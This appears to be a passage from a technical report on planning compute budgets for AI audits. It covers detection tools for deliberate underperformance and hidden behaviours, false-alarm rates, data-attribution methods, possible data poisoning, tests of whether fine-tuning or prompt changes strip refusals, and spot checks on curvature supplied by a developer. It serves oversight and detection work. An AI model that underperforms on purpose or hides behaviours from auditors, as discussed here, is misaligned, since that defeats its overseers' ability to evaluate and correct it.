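
odds after = odds before × (rate of this result with the behaviour / rate without it)

The introspection adapter from the previous section is an example of a weak tool. For its reports of deliberate underperformance, the two rates were 33.0% and 15.8%, so one such report multiplies the odds by 2.1. If the starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, a report raises it to 19% and an answer without a report lowers it to 8%.

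Neither result reaches the 30% threshold, so a single answer can't change this auditor's verdict and is useless even if it takes none of the budget. Two independent reports would raise the probability to 33%, just enough to change the verdict. But two answers from the same model are unlikely to be independent, since whatever caused one false report could easily cause another.

The calculation is impossible without a false-alarm rate. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested, investigators succeeded in 22.2% of runs, but the benchmark has no harmless models and so gives no false-alarm rate. Starting again from 10%, the meaning of a result depends almost entirely on that missing number:

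| False-alarm rate | Probability after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 8% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |
| 22.2% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 6% | 13% |

A tool like this can suggest where to look, but its findings should carry little weight in a verdict until someone confirms them in another way. The same applies to Hessian spectra and input curvature, which have no measured error rate on safety failures. An unsuccessful search also proves little. The last column shows that even with very few false alarms, finding nothing lowers the probability only from 10% to 8%.

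Measuring a false-alarm rate takes many harmless models. If a tool raises no false alarm on ten of them, its true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 harmless models without a false alarm.

### Matching methods to questions

| Audit question | Try first | Second-order method | Access needed | Escalate if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a hidden behaviour? | Varied sampling with a judge | None with a known success rate | Inputs and outputs, including raw text completion | A strange answer recurs and its source matters |
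| Which fine-tuning documents caused a behaviour? | Keyword search, classifier or vector filter | EK-FAC influence | Documents and activations, then gradients | The top documents look no worse than random ones, or removing them changes little |
| Which pretraining documents caused it? | Keyword search or the company's own index | EK-FAC influence on filtered documents | Searchable data, then gradients | The base model shows the behaviour, and a pilot has found planted documents |
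| Has the model memorised certain texts? | Recitation test | Activation along flat directions of a K-FAC fit | The texts and output probabilities, then activations and gradients | The company withholds the texts, and a pilot has measured the error rate |
| Could a small change of prompt remove a refusal? | Real word substitutions | Input HVPs | Output probabilities, then gradients over the embeddings | An important refusal has a suspiciously small gradient, and the token-swap check has succeeded |
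| Could fine-tuning remove the safeguards? | Short harmful fine-tuning runs | Top eigenvalue or overlap score | Permission to fine-tune, then gradients | The company forbids fine-tuning but allows gradients, and even then only for leads |

For hidden behaviours, memorisation, prompt changes and fine-tuning, auditors can observe the failure directly with the first method, so predictions from curvature add little. They are more useful for attribution, because the direct test requires retraining the model once for each omitted document, which is infeasible for millions of documents.

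### Stages and stopping rules

Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the attribution method closest to exact differentiation of the training run that their compute and time allow. This makes sense for a researcher who needs the most accurate ranking. An auditor has other uses for the budget, and only needs a ranking good enough to pass a retraining check, so it is better to start with the methods that take least compute:

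| Stage | Stop when | Continue to the next stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The sample had a 95% chance of catching a behaviour at the rate that matters | Someone has reproduced a harmful behaviour, and its source would affect the verdict or the remedy |
| White-box tests without curvature | Removing the top documents weakens the behaviour clearly more than random removal | Removal has no such effect, or the top documents look random |
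| Curvature pilot with a planted answer | The method has run on ten models with a plant and ten without | It finds at least eight of the ten plants, and at least three more than the best method without curvature |
| Full-scale attribution | The latest tenth of the documents supplies less than 1% of the top 1,000 | There is a set of documents to test |
| Retraining checks | Five planned seeds, or ten if the first five are inconclusive, have run | (Report the result, or report that the cause is unresolved) |

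The thresholds in the table are reasonable defaults rather than established standards, and the auditor should fix them before seeing any results.

**Behavioural tests.** If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of answers, an auditor needs about 3/*p* answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a rate of one in 50,000, that is 150,000 answers. At 400 tokens each, generating and judging them takes about 66 GPU-hours.

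Spreading the tests evenly is inefficient if the only goal is to find failures. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that gives more trials to scenarios where failures seem likely and serious. With 6% of the full trial budget, it found 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found, and 3.5 times as much as an even split of the same trials. But the paper warns against assuming that a scenario with few trials is safe, since it has not been properly examined. The auditor should therefore draw the 150,000 answers at random and use an adaptive policy for additional tests.

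Shortcuts that save compute in ordinary benchmarking are less useful in audits. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers ranked models nearly the same way on one large benchmark with 100 to 200 times less compute. For tests of agents, the reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times. Rankings also depend on models' typical performance, while auditors are often looking for one rare failure that a smaller test would probably miss.

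Tests of dangerous capabilities need a different stopping rule. UK AISI found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens on cyber tasks than typical evaluations allow, and that the extra tokens let them solve some tasks for the first time. The institute later extended the test to software engineering, mathematics and other areas. Before concluding that a model lacks a capability, the auditor should rerun a few of the failed tasks with at least ten times the token limit.

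Adding a tool can also make a search worse. Investigators who could read Petri's summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for those with chat alone. But they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. On the hardest models in the same benchmark, nine of twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. It is therefore worth running some investigators with chat alone.

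White-box tests that don't use curvature, namely vector filters and gradient similarity, come next, but only once the auditor has a specific behaviour to trace. A retraining check on the documents these tests rank highest then either settles the question or gives the auditor a reason to escalate.

In the pilot, the auditor trains a small model on 10 million tokens of ordinary data, mixed with a few hundred documents that teach a harmless habit without naming it. For example, worked sums that always round up might make the model overestimate quantities in general. The auditor then measures the habit and checks whether EK-FAC, keyword search and gradient similarity each rank the planted documents near the top. Ten models trained without planted documents are used to measure how often EK-FAC attributes a habit to documents that didn't cause it.

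Training, curvature fitting and scoring together take about 3.7 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 75 for 20 such models. If a method finds eight of ten planted habits, its true success rate could still be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Planted habits may also be easier to trace than natural ones, and the most influential documents can differ between models. The pilot can therefore show that a method isn't working, but it can't guarantee success at full scale.

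For full-scale attribution, the auditor should score the documents in the order the filter ranked them. If the order carried no information, each tenth of the documents would supply about a tenth of the top 1,000. Once a tenth supplies less than 1% of the top 1,000, the remaining documents probably have little to add, apart from those the filter misjudged. The auditor can check for those by sampling the discarded documents at random.

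Second-order analysis can take resources away from the rest of the audit. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) found that, under a fixed budget, checking computer-aided design programs more thoroughly can make a model's evaluation less reliable, because the budget then covers fewer tasks and independent attempts. An audit that explains one behaviour in detail may likewise miss others.

**Retraining checks.** The auditor should reserve compute for retraining checks before the first stage begins, because they are the only part of the attribution work that tests causes directly. Li and colleagues point out that deleting data also reduces the number of training steps if the number of epochs stays the same, so the random control must lose as much text as the test set does. The auditor should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because stopping at the first favourable result will overstate the evidence.

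### A behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model began to give dangerous medical advice after the company fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens, and the auditor has 5,000 GPU-hours. The second column gives the budget for this case, and the third shows what happens if the fine-tuning set has a billion tokens instead:

| Work | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
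|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests before and after fine-tuning | 220 | 220 |
| Classifier and vector filter | 1 | 110 |
| EK-FAC fit | 50 | 50 |
| Gradients for every document | 3 | 290 |
| 15 retraining runs | 44 | 4,400 |
| Total GPU-hours | 318 | 5,070 |

With 10 million tokens, the whole attribution workflow takes 98 GPU-hours, about 2% of the budget. It may take less, because the auditor can stop after about 45 GPU-hours if removing the vector filter's top documents already has a clear effect. The pilot is not worth running here, because it would take 75 GPU-hours to find out whether a 53-hour calculation is likely to work, and the retraining check will test the answer anyway.

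That leaves about 4,700 GPU-hours, which the auditor should not use for curvature just because they are available. Using 990 of them to sample the fine-tuned model would increase its behavioural sample from 100 million to a billion tokens. The chance of missing a behaviour that appears in one answer in a million would fall from 78% to 8%. But at the earlier rate of one false alarm per 1,000 answers, someone would have to read about 2,500 flagged answers, which would take 83 hours at two minutes each.

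With a billion tokens, the plan no longer fits the budget, mainly because retraining takes 87% of the total. EK-FAC takes only 1%, and dropping it would not bring the total below 5,000 GPU-hours. The auditor would instead reduce the number of seeds. Using three instead of five would cut retraining to about 2,600 GPU-hours and the total to about 3,300, but the audit could then detect only larger effects. The auditor could also train small LoRA adapters instead of all the weights, provided that the adapted model still shows the behaviour.

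### A behaviour that came from pretraining

In the second audit, the base model already gives the dangerous advice before any fine-tuning. The auditor again has 5,000 GPU-hours, and a keyword search has reduced the 15 trillion pretraining tokens to 10 billion:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Behavioural tests on the base and final models | 220 |
| Pilot on 20 small models | 75 |
| EK-FAC fit | 50 |
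| Gradients for 10 billion tokens | 2,900 |
| 15 training runs of a small model | 1,250 |
| Left for repeats and failures | 505 |

Computing gradients takes 58% of the budget. Retraining the full model is infeasible, so the checks use a model with a billion parameters, which takes about 83 GPU-hours to train on 20 billion tokens. These checks are weaker because a model of that size may never learn to give the advice, and if it does, different documents may be responsible.

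The pilot is easy to justify here. It takes 75 GPU-hours and could avoid wasting 2,950, so it saves compute on average if there is more than about a 2.5% chance that it will correctly show the method to be useless.

Whether to score the documents at all is harder to decide. Retraining the full model without the offending documents would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, or about $12 million at the rental price in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The company is more likely to correct the behaviour by fine-tuning, which doesn't require knowing the source. Scoring is therefore worth doing mainly if the company plans to reuse the data for its next model, or if the auditor suspects that someone poisoned the data deliberately.

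The plan also depends heavily on the filter. After the other items, the auditor could score at most 11.7 billion tokens, with no reserve for failures. If the keyword search could only reduce the data to 20 billion tokens, the gradients alone would take 5,800 GPU-hours, which would exceed the budget and force a different choice. Dropping curvature would save only the 50 hours needed to fit it, so the auditor would have to avoid computing gradients for most of the text. A 7-billion-parameter classifier could read the 20 billion tokens in about 200 GPU-hours and send only the most harmful-looking half on for gradient scoring. This would bring the plan back within budget, but the classifier could discard documents that cause harm without looking harmful.

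### Access and staff time

At the same rental price, 5,000 GPU-hours cost $13,700, or about $17,700 at the median advertised price of $3.53. Both figures are at most 6% of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit, which does not include gradients. At $1,500 a day, an engineer costs $13,700 in about nine days, so two weeks spent adapting EK-FAC to an unfamiliar architecture would cost more than all the compute in either example at the lower price.

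In the fine-tuning audit, the 50 GPU-hours needed to fit the curvature cost only $137. If the software works on the company's system without changes, the auditor may as well run EK-FAC alongside gradient similarity. If someone has to write new code first, it makes sense to hold off on EK-FAC until the simpler methods have failed.

GPU-hours can understate the cost of behavioural work when the auditor has to buy access at commercial prices. A single pass of one set of agent tests, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, and Hugging Face estimates $320,000 with eight repeats. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Test material can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Chris Canal, head of the evaluation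 company EquiStamp, on a proposed test that would require undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, several times the price of all 5,000 GPU-hours.

Time and usage limits may constrain an audit more than money does. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. Generating 100 million tokens in five days requires about 230 tokens a second, continuously. An auditor with a lower limit has to reduce the sample, even if the compute budget would cover more. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes these problems to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

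Negotiations over training data should begin before any technical work and have a deadline. The auditor can first ask the company to run a keyword search on its own servers, then ask for gradients on the documents the search finds. These results reveal less than a copy of the dataset would and are enough for most of the workflow. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The audit report should at least name the refused data and the question left open by the refusal.

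### Reusing curvature and gradients

Tracing a second behaviour in the same checkpoint does not require a new EK-FAC fit, but the auditor has to recompute the documents' gradients unless they were stored. The software by Quirke and colleagues can either store gradients or stream them. Streaming computes each gradient, compares it with the queries and discards it, so it needs little storage and no lossy compression.

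Li and colleagues give a formula for when extra preparation pays off:

break-even number of query batches = extra preparation time / time saved per batch

For 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and a 70-billion-parameter model, one version of the LoRIF index took six hours longer to prepare than the older LoGRA index. It saved 865 seconds on each batch of 1,000 queries, which made up for the extra preparation time after 25 batches. A more accurate version needed 295 batches. LoRIF needs less storage and scored better in the reported tests, but speed is a poor reason to choose between the two because no ordinary audit involves that many queries.

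Building the LoRIF index took about 370 GPU-hours, and each batch of queries then took minutes. Streaming the same examples instead would take roughly 360 GPU-hours for every batch. The index therefore saves compute once the auditor has a second batch of queries.

A second streaming pass for the pretraining audit would take another 2,900 GPU-hours, more than the budget allows, so the auditor must either choose every query before the first pass or store an index. At the storage rates that Li and colleagues report for LoRIF, an index of 10 billion tokens would take about 1.8 to 7.4 terabytes. However, they have tested LoRIF on large models only with fine-tuning data, and its compression loses some accuracy. An index also applies to only one checkpoint, so a company that updates its model monthly would need a new index every month.

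Different auditors could also share these results. Hugging Face argues that companies, academics and auditors repeatedly pay for the same evaluations because few of them publish detailed outputs. Three auditors who each fitted curvature for the same model would waste money in the same way. Publishing the fit might reveal too much about the model and its data, but the company could keep it on its own servers for the next auditor.

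### Curvature supplied by the developer

Developers could go further and compute the curvature during training. They already have the hardware, the data and engineers who know the system. If there is enough memory to process all the layers at once, fitting EK-FAC for the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 31 GPU-hours. Fitting it at ten checkpoints would take 310 GPU-hours, about 0.007% of the pretraining compute. Those fits would also make it possible to run SOURCE, which outside auditors can rarely do themselves because they lack the checkpoints.

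Saving gradients for all the training data is less practical. Ordinary training adds up the gradients in each batch, so the developer would need extra code to separate them by document. Even at LoRIF's lower storage rate, the gradients for 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 petabytes. An auditor could reasonably request curvature at several checkpoints, the checkpoints themselves and a searchable index of the training text.

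The objection is that the auditor would have to trust the company's calculation. The company could fit the curvature to the wrong checkpoint or an unrepresentative sample, by mistake or on purpose, or apply so much damping that the differences between documents disappear. Non-public material also does not always support a developer's conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, with access to additional internal material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a review of this kind tests the argument and may not reveal a wrong number in a supplied matrix.

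Spot checks can reduce the problem. The auditor should ask for the eigenvalues without damping, then recompute some of them from gradients on an independent sample. A sample of a million tokens would take about 0.3 GPU-hours. If the company had altered the results for 5% of the layers, a random check of 59 layers would have about a 95% chance of including an altered one. Brundage and colleagues already expect auditors at their second level to reproduce a sample of the company's evaluations and to confirm that the audited model is the deployed one. Checking a sample of the curvature would be a natural extension. However, the auditor should not write the company's fitting code, because that would create the conflict Desai describes, in which a firm assesses controls it helped to design.

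Missing documents are harder to detect than altered eigenvalues. If the company leaves a harmful document out of the searchable data, the auditor will not find it even if the curvature is correct. As a partial check, the auditor can choose passages that the model can recite and ask the company to find them in its index. The company would need to explain any missing passage.

The auditor's own retraining check can catch some of the errors that false curvature causes. A bad ranking may put documents at the top that did not cause the behaviour, but removing them should not weaken the behaviour more than random removal does. A bad ranking can also put the responsible documents so low that nobody tests them. An auditor can therefore rely on supplied curvature to find documents that may be responsible, but not to certify that the training data contains none.
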